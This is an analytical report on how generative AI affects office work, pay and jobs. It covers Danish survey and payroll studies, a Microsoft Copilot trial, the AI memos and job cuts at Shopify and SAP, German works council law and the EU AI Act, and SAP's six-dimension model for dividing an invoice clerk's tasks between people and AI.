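Training could produce this result without making anyone worse at using AI. Suppose five clerks start using a chatbot on their own and each saves 60 minutes a week. A course then persuades five more clerks to use it, and each saves 20 minutes. The average falls from 60 minutes to 40, although the first five still save as much as before. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest another reason, which is that employers who offer training without encouragement may mainly want to prevent misuse. Users with training were especially likely to report new work on ethics and compliance.

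Average time savings were modest even with encouragement. In the 2025 estimates, users whose employers encouraged AI use saved 3.6% of their working hours and other users saved 2.2%, or about 86 and 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Occupation mattered more than encouragement. Marketing staff saved 6.8% of their hours with encouragement and 4.6% without it, while teachers saved 1.0% and 0.6%.

### New tasks

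About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative said chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% of those whose employers were active. Of the three initiatives, training had the strongest link to new tasks. About 16% of users reported them when training was their employer's only initiative.

About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that AI use was ethical and legal, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing routines. Office clerks, for instance, reported checking AI-written documents and making sure nobody gave AI confidential information. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% still reported extra work because of AI, mostly dealing with their students' use of it.

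These figures are compatible with Henseke's European results, which were too imprecise to rule out new tasks for one AI user in ten. Respondents in Denmark had to judge whether a task was new and whether chatbots had caused it.

The higher share in active workplaces could be good or bad for employees, because the survey counts different kinds of new tasks together. One clerk's firm may have deliberately made checking AI output part of the job, with a clear responsibility for it. Another clerk may now have to check a colleague's careless AI-written letters on top of all their other work.

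### Testing for an effect on pay

In late 2024, chatbot users earned more than other people in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged them to use chatbots and 4% if not, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and experience. But people who take up new tools early may already have earned more before they used chatbots.

To deal with this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in pay instead of levels. The table shows a made-up example, with monthly pay in Danish kroner.

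| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 40,000 | 42,400 | 6% |
| Non-users | 37,000 | 38,850 | 5% |

In December 2024, chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users. Most of the gap already existed in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and hardly anyone could have used a chatbot at work. Pay grew by 6% for users and 5% for non-users, so chatbots could have added only about one percentage point.

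Even that extra point may have a cause other than chatbots. The method assumes that without chatbots, both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups' pay was growing at different rates before chatbots arrived. If users in the example were already gaining half a point a year on non-users before 2022, they would have gained the extra point over two years anyway, and the estimated effect of chatbots would be zero.

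Humlum and Vestergaard found that the pay gap between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT, and that users' pay was already growing slightly faster. After they adjusted for that trend, the effect on earnings was close to zero. Their 95% confidence intervals rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction two years after the launch. They also found no effect on hours.

Chatbot users whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training saw no visible extra growth in pay. Neither did daily users or people with new AI-related tasks. No occupation showed a clear effect, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Hours worked did not differ noticeably between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and other workplaces.

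Occupation was the only outcome that changed in the official records. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's launch. Pay for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise the average. People often change occupation because the new one pays more, so chatbots may explain little of the faster growth. Employers' initiatives made little difference to how often users moved.

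The 2025 version used pay records up to June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1%. The newer version adds six months of records but has a wider range, which means the estimate is less precise, not that an effect has appeared. The researchers also now compare users only with non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbots, instead of with all non-users.

They also changed their explanation. In 2025 they stressed that the gains were small and little of them reached workers' pay. In 2026 they argue that workplaces absorb the gains by reorganising tasks, a change that official statistics on pay and hours don't record.

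### Why workers can save time and earn the same

Part of the answer is that users saved only about 3% of their working hours on average, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. If Danish employers had turned the whole 3% into higher pay, the researchers would have detected it. If employers had passed on half, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which is too little for this study to distinguish from zero. So workers did not receive all of the average gain, but they could have received some.

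This doesn't explain why people who save more than an hour on each day they use a chatbot saw no faster pay growth than non-users. One hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day.

Saving time raises workers' pay only if their employer notices the extra work and agrees to a raise. An invoice clerk who finishes matching early and spends the rest of the day calling suppliers does more for the firm, but otherwise earns the same salary. In Denmark, about 85% of users who saved time, or about 64% of all users, spent at least some of that time on other tasks. Fewer than 10% of those who saved time took more breaks or leisure.

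Some workers may value an easier day enough to settle for the same pay. Others probably overestimate how much time they save. Fixed pay scales are a less convincing explanation, because software developers mostly negotiate their own pay and did no better than teachers, whose unions negotiate centrally.

About 98% of chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings. From such answers, the researchers estimated in 2025 that only 3% to 7% of the time saved turned into higher pay. Someone who earns 40,000 kroner a month and saves 3% of their hours would gain about 40 to 80 kroner a month. The researchers advise caution about the exact figures because official pay records are not precise enough to confirm them.

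These findings are about chatbots in 2024. An agent that matches a month of invoices changes a clerk's job more than a chatbot that drafts a reminder letter does, so both the need for guidance and the effect on pay could be larger now.

### Newer figures on Danish jobs

More recent data are less reassuring about employment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They projected each firm's employment from its growth before 2023, then compared actual employment with that projection. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11% further below its projected path than at comparable firms without AI.

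The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and they reduced hiring most in occupations suited to AI. Wages did not change in response, which matches Humlum and Vestergaard's findings. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the bank found no clear evidence of an effect on total employment in Denmark, and one of its governors, Signe Krogstrup, said this suggested that people had found jobs elsewhere.

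The extra year of data only partly explains the disagreement about jobs, because the gap had already reached about 6% two years after adoption. The two teams also studied different groups. The central bank's firms were using AI by 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard's group includes workplaces that may have started encouraging chatbots just before the late 2024 survey. Large workplaces also supply more of the answers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, and large firms showed no decline in the central bank's data.

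Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall. A firm that plans to stay small may buy AI as part of the same plan. They measured whether firms used AI, not what firms told their staff about it, so their results can't show whether guidance affects hiring.

### A randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot

A randomised trial removes much of the doubt about cause because workers are given the tool at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Copilot, which they could use or ignore. The researchers followed them for six months through the software's logs. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

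Workers had been spending almost 12 hours a week on email. Those who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less than those who did not. Many of them hardly used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks. Roughly 36 in every 100 workers became such regular users because they were given access. If those 36 account for the whole saving of 130 hours per 100 workers, each saved 3.6 hours a week. That figure is an overestimate if occasional users also saved time.

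Other work hardly changed. People with Copilot spent as long in meetings as before and completed about as many documents, and the researchers saw no sign that they had taken on new responsibilities. This doesn't contradict the Danish reports of new tasks, because a new duty for one user in ten could easily fail to show up in logs of email, meetings and documents.

The researchers suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. A clerk can use Copilot to get through an inbox faster, but can't shorten the Monday meeting unless everyone in it agrees. Most workers in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Having more such colleagues made no clear difference, but even in the half of the sample where Copilot was more common among close colleagues, an average of only 37% of them had it.

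Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in their use, more than twice as much as their previous habits with email, meetings and documents. All of these firms had volunteered for the trial, so the range is probably wider among firms in general.

Dillon and colleagues mention training and management as possible reasons for the differences between firms, but had no data on either. Because the trial randomised access to Copilot within each firm but not guidance, it gives strong evidence that Copilot cut time spent on email and only weak evidence that an employer's support affects how much people use it.

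### Experiments on guidance

Some recent experiments come closer than the Copilot trial to testing guidance. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment that tested set procedures for working with AI and ways to change how people think about it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an education experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a course lasting a few days in which they taught themselves to write precise requests and check the answers. Testing a course like this can show whether practice helps, but a manager can also change what the job consists of, which private study cannot do.

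*When Less Is More* (2026) examines an AI mandate at a company that set its employees a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant and later lowered it. After the change, work-related queries held up better than other queries, and sales rose among the employees whose individual results the researchers could see. The higher target had apparently led employees to make many queries that did little for their work. The study can't show whether a target was better than none, because the company introduced the original one in all its branches at once. The researchers also couldn't see what employees did with the assistant's answers, only what they asked it.

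## What Shopify and SAP told their own staff

SAP has published no survey results on whether bosses demanded that staff use AI, so employers' own messages are better evidence for that part of Fortune's headline. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, told its staff in 2025 that they had to use AI. SAP's known messages to its staff in 2026 were mostly about jobs and budgets. Both companies sell software and have strong reasons to promote AI, so they don't represent employers in general. Their messages show how much guidance came with the push for AI at two prominent companies.

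### Shopify's AI mandate

Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, published the memo on social media in April 2025 after hearing that it was leaking. It made using AI well a basic expectation of everyone at the company, executives included, and it set some more specific requirements:

- Project teams had to rely mainly on AI when building their first prototypes.
- Performance reviews, including those by colleagues, would contain questions about AI use.
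- Teams that wanted more people or resources first had to show why AI could not do the work.

In return, staff had a company chatbot, and developers had several AI coding tools. Employees could share prompts in internal chat channels, and Lütke promised to set aside time for AI in monthly business reviews. Learning was to be "self directed". Lütke accepted that using AI well is a skill and that many people give up after one disappointing answer. He expected feedback from colleagues to help.

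The memo offered tools, encouragement and some help from colleagues, but it offered no training course and set no rules on what employees could paste into a chatbot. Companies usually put such rules in separate policies, so Shopify may well have had them.

The requirement for teams that want more staff comes closest to a plan for the job. If the wholesale firm had the same rule and its accounts team wanted a second invoice clerk, the manager would have to work out which invoices an agent could match and which needed a person. That planning is useful, but a team that never asks for more staff could go years without a manager looking at how AI has changed its jobs.

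A mandate like this might lead employees to have AI draft their replies to customers, but leave them to work out how on their own. In SAP's survey, some of them could truthfully say that the organisation had started the change, and others that they had decided on it without guidance. Only the second answer would count towards SAP's 32%.

Shopify's mandate set no number of queries for staff to reach, unlike the target in *When Less Is More*. Employees therefore had less reason to run pointless queries, but they still had a reason to make their AI use visible to the colleagues who would review them.

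The memo's effect on staffing is hard to judge because Shopify was already shrinking before it. The company went from about 8,300 employees at the end of 2023 to about 8,100 a year later, so a further fall would not by itself show that the new rule on adding staff had worked.

In Bick and colleagues' survey of American employees, 44% had no encouragement, tools or training for using AI. If employers that require AI use provide at least one of these, at most about 56% of American employees could be under a mandate. The true share is probably much lower, because employers can encourage AI use without requiring it.

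### SAP's messages in 2026

SAP's staff had already been through two rounds of cuts. A restructuring in 2024 affected about 10,000 jobs, mainly through voluntary departures and retraining. Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) reports that about 3,500 people left, but heise online's *Like brushing your teeth* gives that figure for Germany alone, with about 10,000 jobs reportedly lost worldwide. In July 2025, chief executive Christian Klein said SAP would make smaller, more regular cuts of 1% or sometimes 2% of jobs a year, according to dpa-AFX's *'Kulturwandel'* (2025). He also said AI would change practically every job function at the company.

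The main messages of 2026 reached the public in different ways, and some went to journalists rather than staff.

| Date | Message | Audience or channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | SAP will reorganise its board to focus on AI | All staff, by email |
| June | SAP may have no human software developers in three to four years | An Australian newspaper |
| Early July | SAP will limit hiring, travel and spending on suppliers | Staff, by email |
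| Late November | SAP has made no decisions on further measures | Journalists |
| Early December | Klein will not guarantee that current roles will survive | German news report |

SAP may have told its staff more in private meetings. The table includes only what became public, which tends to skew towards bad news.

The March email was about leadership roles. Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Klein Reorganizes Board to Focus on Developing AI* (2026) reports that Klein handed responsibility for sales to another board member, Thomas Saueressig. Later that month, Klein announced a unit of several hundred people to get customers using SAP's AI, and engineering teams that would build AI applications with customers from July, according to Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Pushes AI Turnaround With New Teams, Use-Based Pricing* (2026). Staff could see from these plans where SAP expected to grow, but the plans were mainly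 about selling AI to customers.

Klein's remarks in June affected SAP's developers much more personally. He told the Australian Financial Review there was "a chance" that nobody at SAP would be developing software in three to four years. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that Klein did not expect this to mean fewer employees overall. SAP would need more data scientists and more product managers who understand business and can create software by describing it to an AI. A developer who read the interview would have learned which skills SAP wanted, but not whether SAP would help developers learn them or how many new jobs there would be.

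In early July, SAP told staff by email that it would stop most hiring and non-essential travel and cut spending on suppliers. SAP confirmed the move, according to The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI*. It would still hire for selected roles, "mainly core AI roles", as quoted in PYMNTS's *SAP Hiring Less as It Focuses on Core AI Jobs*. In the email, as reported, SAP told managers whom they could hire and what they could spend, but not how existing staff should work with AI.

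Press reports differ on why SAP needed the money. The Next Web describes the limits on travel and hiring as a way to fund a large push into AI, while 404 Media's *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring* attributes them to the soaring cost of AI. Both explanations could be true. If SAP were saving to invest in AI, employees would have no reason to use less of it, but if its AI bills were already too high, they would need to know which uses were worth paying for. A current employee told 404 Media the following month that the limits were still in place, with exceptions for travel and hires related to AI.

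On 26 November, Bloomberg reported that SAP was considering cutting at least 10,000 jobs, about 9% of its workforce, as part of a restructuring around AI. The number could still change in talks with employee representatives. *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises this and other German press coverage. SAP had asked every department to show where it could cut jobs, with a focus on product development and sales. One insider told the business magazine WirtschaftsWoche that lists were already circulating and that some departments were supposed to lose up to 20% of their jobs. The insider expected SAP to announce the programme with its annual results in late January 2027.

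SAP replied that AI was changing its business quickly and that roles would "naturally change over time". It told Fore that it had made no decisions on further measures and would not comment on speculation. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report that a plan was being prepared, since a company can ask every department for savings, and even draw up lists, before its board decides anything. The lack of a final decision is little comfort to employees in those departments, though.

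*SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026) reports that in early December Klein declined to guarantee that employees' present work would continue. The headline refers to a job guarantee, but the report uses the German word *Tätigkeiten*, which means the work people do. SAP could end a developer's current role and still employ that person as a product manager. Klein's refusal therefore fits the June message that the workforce would change shape, and does not by itself mean that people will lose their employment.

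### Will SAP employ fewer people?

SAP's leaders have given staff different impressions of how AI will affect jobs. Klein has stressed that new jobs will appear as others go. *CFO of $320 billion software firm* (Fore, 2025) reports that Dominik Asam, the finance chief, said in 2025 that AI would let SAP "afford to have less people", and warned that getting it wrong would be a "catastrophe". More recently, Asam said it would be surprising if SAP did not reduce its workforce (Human Resources Director, *SAP explores 10,000 job cuts as AI disrupts its business model*, 2026). Klein and Asam may have had different periods in mind, but employees planning a career would want to know which of them to believe.

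Netzwoche says SAP's total headcount could stay stable even if it makes the cuts, because Klein sees a need for 400 to 500 more data scientists and SAP also needs people to introduce its new products to customers. The data scientists would replace only 4% to 5% of 10,000 lost jobs, so SAP would have to create about 9,500 jobs in other roles to keep its headcount level. It has done something similar before. Cornelißen cites a heise report that SAP has added about 15,000 jobs since the 2024 restructuring.

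A stable headcount would not mean that the same people kept their jobs, since SAP could let 10,000 people go and hire 10,000 others. The outcome for current staff depends on how many of the new jobs go to them and what training they get first.

SAP is cutting jobs even though its revenue rose 13% and its operating profit 18% in the third quarter of 2026. Its share price has fallen over the year, however, as investors worry that AI agents could replace some of the software it sells. Management could reasonably argue that waiting until profits fell would leave less money for retraining and severance pay. Employee representatives could reply that a company with growing profits can afford to retrain more people.

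### Tools, training and trust at SAP

In a September 2025 presentation, SAP (2025) reported that it had given its assistant Joule to more than 100,000 employees and AI extensions to 6,000 developers. Staff could experiment with at least 48 language models. SAP had also formed teams from its IT and business departments to look for opportunities and build pilots. It then introduced AI into selected steps of its business processes, such as extracting data from invoices. SAP's own invoice clerks may therefore have had a more deliberate introduction to AI than many other employees.

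These figures measure how widely SAP distributed AI, not how well employees learned to use it or whether they and their managers agreed on how their jobs should change. SAP told heise online in 2025 that it was investing in training and in hiring for growth areas, but it did not say in that statement how many people it would train or for which jobs. The 2024 restructuring included retraining, and a developer retrained as a data scientist would have had more guidance than a memo could provide.

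In July 2025 Eberhard Schick, who then chaired the works council (the employees' elected representatives) at SAP's parent company, called on SAP to spend money on training its staff, especially in AI, instead of on severance pay. Andreas Hahn, who chaired SAP's European Works Council, thought the annual cuts served short-term financial goals more than a strategic transformation. The council also complained of a "lack of transparent and clear communication" about the savings and their effects on SAP's sites and customers. That complaint was about the 2025 job cuts, not about how staff should use AI, but people who don't know whether they will keep their jobs may find it hard to plan how those jobs should change.

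Schick lost the chair in April 2026. According to IG Metall's *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt* (2026), the list the trade union supported won the most votes in the works council election, with 24%, but none of the leading posts. Schick argued that a united council could achieve more for staff given the challenges of AI. The result shows that SAP's employee representatives are divided, but IG Metall's account of the new leadership is not neutral, because its side lost the leading posts.

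The available measures of employees' trust in SAP's leaders are old. TechCentral's *SAP staff morale plunges* (2024) reports that 38% of SAP's German employees had "full trust" in the executive board in June 2024, the lowest share in at least three years. *SAP Employee Trust Reduces as AI & Cloud Restructuring Booms* (Sharma, 2025) gives a figure of 59%, down from more than 80% in 2021. The article appeared in November 2025, but it describes the restructuring of January 2024 as if it were new, so its survey probably dates from 2024 too. The 38% counts only German staff with full trust, which may explain why it is lower.

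Both surveys took place during a restructuring, and trust could have fallen because of the job cuts, the way managers explained them, or both. Neither survey can show how staff reacted to Klein's remarks in 2026. Sharma also reports that about 70% of employees still had confidence in SAP's strategy, which suggests that some of them agreed with the strategy but distrusted the people in charge.

### What German law requires

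Germany's Works Constitution Act limits SAP's freedom to decide how much to tell its German staff about AI, because it gives rights to both works councils and individual employees. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington, advises companies to check early whether they have to involve the works council.

An employer that plans working methods or processes that use AI must inform the works council in good time, then discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. The council can bring in an expert to help it assess the AI. This is a right to information and consultation, so the employer can still go ahead if the council objects.

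In some cases the employer also needs the council's agreement. For AI, the most important is the use of software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An invoice-matching agent that records how quickly each clerk corrects its mistakes would probably count, even if the firm did not intend to monitor anyone. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides.

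The works council also has a say in training when an employer changes people's work so much that their existing skills are no longer enough. This could apply to SAP's developers if the company expects them to become product managers or data scientists.

The Act's provisions for individual employees come closest to requiring guidance. An employer must tell employees how planned changes to technology or working methods will affect their workplace and the content of their job. Once it is clear that an employee's job will change and their skills will not be enough, the employer must discuss with them how they could adapt. The employee may bring a works council member along. If an employer follows these rules carefully, employees whose jobs it redesigns around AI should rarely be left without any guidance.

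The rules work less well when employees start using AI on their own. The duty to inform applies to changes the employer plans, so it may not cover changes employees make themselves, like those in SAP's survey. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court decided a related case about a medical technology company that had let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser and had issued guidelines for it. The works council asked the court to stop this because the company had not obtained its agreement. The court refused, partly because the company had no access to the data in employees' private accounts and so could not use it to monitor them. A works council may therefore have more influence over an official company chatbot than over the informal use that Arntz and colleagues found to be more common in Germany.

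Employers and works councils can fill this gap with a written agreement. The *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) from HUMAINE, a federally funded research centre, offers them a model text with explanations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) strongly recommends that companies decide whether to ban AI, allow it or instruct staff to use it, because allowing it without rules creates risks such as copyright problems.

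### What SAP must say about job cuts

If SAP plans a restructuring that could seriously disadvantage a large part of its German workforce, it must inform the works council fully and in good time, and discuss the plan with it. The council can't veto job cuts, but it can insist on a social plan, which is an agreement on severance pay and other help for those affected. If talks fail, a conciliation board can impose a social plan.

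Human Resources Director reports that SAP had not presented its plans to employee representatives by 26 November. This may have been lawful, because early internal thinking does not trigger the duty to inform. If WirtschaftsWoche's insider is right about lists and targets for individual departments, the plan was more advanced and SAP had a stronger reason to inform the works council. Anonymous accounts are not enough to show that SAP broke the law. SAP also has a legitimate reason for some of its public silence, since announcing a final number before the talks would suggest that it did not intend to listen.

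Employees cannot easily find out how well they are protected either. According to Cornelißen, Bloomberg reported that the works council had negotiated a job guarantee in Germany in 2026 that would last until 2028. heise disputed this and reported that the existing agreement on job security would expire at the end of 2026. IG Metall's Heidelberg office had criticised the new agreement in October because it did not expressly rule out compulsory redundancies and dealt mainly with the size of severance payments. Bloomberg's version and IG Metall's criticism could both be partly right if the new agreement runs until 2028 but protects severance payments better than jobs.

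These German rules do not cover most of SAP's global workforce. The insider quoted by WirtschaftsWoche said that the more people volunteered to leave in Germany, the fewer would have to go in the United States. American employees' jobs could therefore depend on German talks in which they have no vote.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, addresses training more directly. Since February 2025, the original version of Article 4 has required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with these systems have enough "AI literacy". AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Companies have to take into account what their staff already know and what they use the AI for.

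Article 4 does not require a particular course or certificate. In its 2025 guidance, the European Commission says that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should learn about specific risks, such as made-up information, and that only asking staff to read a tool's instructions may not be enough. An employer that told its staff to use AI and left them to work out the risks alone would therefore have had trouble showing that it complied, unless the staff already knew enough.

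In November 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken the article. Companies would no longer have a general duty to ensure AI literacy. Instead, the EU's member states and the Commission would encourage companies to promote it. How much Article 4 requires of SAP in December 2026 depends on whether lawmakers adopted that proposal, and in what form. Companies that use AI for sensitive purposes that the Act classes as high-risk also have separate duties to assign trained people to oversee it.

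Even the original, stricter text would have left much of the problem found in SAP's survey unsolved. It covers whether employees understand AI, which makes it similar to training and, to some extent, rules on permitted use. It does not require a manager to decide which tasks a clerk should keep or what the clerk should do with freed-up time. The German duty to discuss changes with individual employees goes further here, but it begins only when the employer plans the change.

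### Does SAP's conduct undermine its survey?

SAP's job cuts have almost no bearing on whether its survey is accurate. The cuts don't change what 4,016 people said about their own work, and SAP had published the results on its blog by late July, well before Bloomberg's report of 26 November. The survey's weaknesses, such as its unexplained sample and the wording of its categories, would be just as serious without the cuts.

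SAP's plans give it another reason to describe AI's effects as large. It still wants to sell AI to customers, and it may now also have to justify a restructuring around AI to its own staff. These motives are a reason to check its interpretation carefully, but they aren't evidence that the 88% or the 51% is wrong.

SAP's record is more relevant to whether it follows its own advice that employers should deliberately decide how people and AI divide the work. In its favour, SAP has given staff tools, tested AI in selected business processes and named some of the roles it will need. Klein wrote in a Fortune commentary in May that humans should set priorities and remain accountable while AI systems coordinate and carry out the work.

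The reported restructuring fits that advice less well. If SAP set savings targets first, managers would have to meet them by finding work for AI to take over. Krauss warns against starting from efficiency like this. But departments may instead have worked out their savings by examining each task, in which case the targets would be the result of job redesign. It is unclear from the press reports whether the targets or the redesign came first.

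Shopify and SAP both gave their staff some guidance. Shopify made a clear demand and supplied tools, but employees largely had to teach themselves. SAP supplied tools and a general idea of which roles would grow, but its public statements left individual employees unsure whether their own role would survive. A developer at SAP could have good AI training and an encouraging manager but still not know what job to prepare for.

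## SAP's proposal for redesigning jobs

SAP proposes to address undirected change by redesigning jobs, deliberately deciding which tasks go to people, to AI, or to both. Its researchers contrast two approaches. An "AI maximalist" gives AI every task it can do and leaves people the rest. A "symbiotic strategist" decides who should do each task based on the strengths and risks of people and AI, and tries to protect the parts of a job that people find meaningful.

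The two approaches differ most on tasks that AI can do but an employer may have reason to keep for people. If an agent learns to write acceptable replies to angry suppliers, for example, a maximalist would give it that task at once, while a symbiotic strategist might leave the task with the invoice clerk because suppliers trust someone they know.

SAP favours the symbiotic strategist. It accepts that maximalists may get more output in the short term, but predicts that they will lose their employees' trust and motivation by treating human work as "what's left over", and that this loss will eventually cancel out the gains. SAP offers no data for this prediction.

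Both approaches come from the SAP lab's report *The Road Ahead*. The report draws on an employee survey, a review of 357 articles, and structured techniques for imagining possible futures, according to an SAP-sponsored article on HR Dive. It makes ten predictions about work, each with two possible outcomes. In one, people come to treat AI either as a teammate or as a tool, according to another sponsored article by TalentCulture (2025).

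SAP's *HR trends in 2026* (2026) checks the predictions against 42 press articles and finds that many signals match the outcomes SAP prefers. This is a weak test because the researchers used the business press to make the predictions, so they were partly comparing the press with itself. Articles about employers redesigning work also don't show how many have done it.

### The six dimensions

To decide who should do a task, SAP's researchers assess it on six dimensions.

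| Dimension | Favours a person | Favours AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment or rules | Ambiguous, unpredictable work | Repeatable work with few exceptions |
| Data quality | Sparse or conflicting information | Structured, labelled, stable data |
| Emotional sensitivity | Emotional tasks, or tasks that build trust | Other tasks |
| Risk | Possible legal, safety or reputational harm | Minor or reversible mistakes |
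| Scale of output | Low volume | High volume and repetition |
| Speed | Time to reflect, challenge and escalate | Decisions needed at once |

SAP doesn't describe the AI side of emotional sensitivity or the human side of scale, so those two entries are the opposites of what it says about the other side.

The dimensions overlap. Repetition is a reason to assign work to AI under both "judgment or rules" and "scale of output", so an employer that just counts how many dimensions favour AI would count repetition twice.

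None of the dimensions covers whether a task is interesting or teaches the person doing it anything. Emotional sensitivity comes closest, but it concerns the people the task affects, such as a supplier or an employee in a difficult performance review. This is a strange gap in a method meant to make work more meaningful. But assigning tasks is only one of six steps in SAP's full model, and one of the other five, which the blog post doesn't list, may address it.

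### Five tasks of an accounts clerk

The table applies the dimensions to five tasks that the invoice clerk at the wholesale firm might have. The ratings are illustrative.

| Task | Judgment or rules | Data | Emotion | Risk | Scale | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match routine invoices to orders | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Tell suppliers when the firm will pay them | AI | AI | Either | AI | AI | AI |
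| Estimate month-end costs not yet invoiced | Either | Person | AI | AI | AI | Either |
| Settle a dispute over damaged goods | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Check outgoing payments for fraud | AI | AI | AI | Person | AI | AI |

Clearly, AI would match the invoices and the clerk would settle the dispute. An AI agent can answer most suppliers and pass upset ones to the clerk. An agent could also calculate the month-end estimates, which accountants call accruals, while the clerk calls the warehouse about deliveries with missing paperwork. Mistakes in these estimates matter little because the real invoice corrects them a few weeks later. SAP already offers an agent for accruals (SAP, 2025).

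The fraud check is harder to assign. Every afternoon the firm sends out about 200 payments, and someone has to check them for duplicates and sudden changes of bank details. The work follows known patterns, the data are tidy, and there are many payments and little time. But money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover, and the firm may have to explain to an auditor why it paid.

AI does better than the clerk on every dimension except risk, so it comes out ahead if all six count equally. The clerk comes out ahead if risk counts more than five times as much as each of the other dimensions. SAP gives no weights. It mentions "thresholds and trade-offs" but leaves employers to set them.

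SAP writes that high-risk tasks need people "in the loop", so an employer could rule out full automation for any high-risk task. It would still have to decide how much risk counts as high, since even a wrongly matched invoice can lead to a wrong payment.

If the agent and the clerk share the task, the agent could screen all 200 payments and send the doubtful ones to the clerk, but the firm would still have to decide how doubtful a payment must be. If the agent passes on 40 a day and each takes six minutes, the clerk spends four hours on them. If it passes on five, the clerk needs half an hour, but more fraud will probably get through.

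SAP can fairly argue that a hospital and a wholesaler face different risks and can't use the same weights. But without a worked example of a conflict, two managers could apply the model to the same job and reach opposite answers. SAP could find out how often this happens by asking several managers to assess the same job separately.

The dimensions also divide up only the tasks a job already has, so they don't help the firm decide what the clerk should do with the hours the agent saves. In SAP's paid article in Fortune, Krauss reports that 47% of employees had received no specific guidance on this.

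### SAP's argument, step by step

SAP's case for redesigning jobs has four steps.

1. Jobs are changing without direction.
2. Undirected change leads to confusion, overwork and unsafe use of AI.
3. Deliberate redesign avoids these problems.
4. Employers should therefore redesign jobs deliberately.

SAP's survey of 4,016 employees and managers partly supports the claim that jobs are changing without direction. In 51% of cases, employees decided on the change without guidance or it just happened over time. However, the respondents may not be typical of employees in general.

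SAP says that employees whose jobs change without direction "might" end up confused, overworked or burned out, but gives no figures to support this. If the questionnaire covered burnout, SAP could compare employees who changed their jobs alone with those whose managers directed the change. Makridis found that, among people who had changed employers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with more burnout. This gives SAP's claim some independent support, but the group was small and the finding doesn't prove a cause.

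SAP also asserts that deliberately redesigning jobs solves the problem. But a manager could deliberately give the clerk every doubtful payment and the disputes of two departments, and leave the clerk as overworked as before. BCG's figures on clear strategy and the Danish research on employer support don't test SAP's claim, because neither isolated the effect of redesigning jobs.

Even if all of this is true, employers should redesign a job only if the benefits justify the effort. Reviewing every task takes managers' time, and they may have to repeat the review whenever AI improves.

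SAP adds that employees who don't redefine their roles might get left behind. This weakens its case against self-directed change, since it implies that employees who change their own jobs benefit.

### Five characteristics of a motivating job

Krauss told HRM Asia that decades of research link meaningful work to five characteristics of a job. They come from the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham, whose *Motivation Through the Design of Work* (1976) set out what researchers now call job characteristics theory:

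- **Skill variety:** the job uses several different skills.
- **Task identity:** the employee completes a whole piece of work from start to finish.
- **Task significance:** the work matters to other people.
- **Autonomy:** the employee decides how and when to do the work.
- **Feedback:** the work itself shows the employee how well it is going.

Hackman and Oldham argued that variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback tells them the results. They combined the five into one score:

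motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Employees rate each characteristic from 1 to 7. The formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, so a job with very little of either gets a low score, however varied it is.

Here is how the score might change for the invoice clerk. In both redesigns, an agent does the routine matching.

| Version of the job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
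|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| The agent sends the clerk one doubtful invoice after another | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| The clerk looks after a group of suppliers and decides when to use the agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |

The agent could take over the same tasks in both redesigns, yet the clerk's job gets much worse in one and better in the other. So besides choosing who does each task, the firm has to decide how the clerk's remaining tasks fit together and how much control the clerk has over them.

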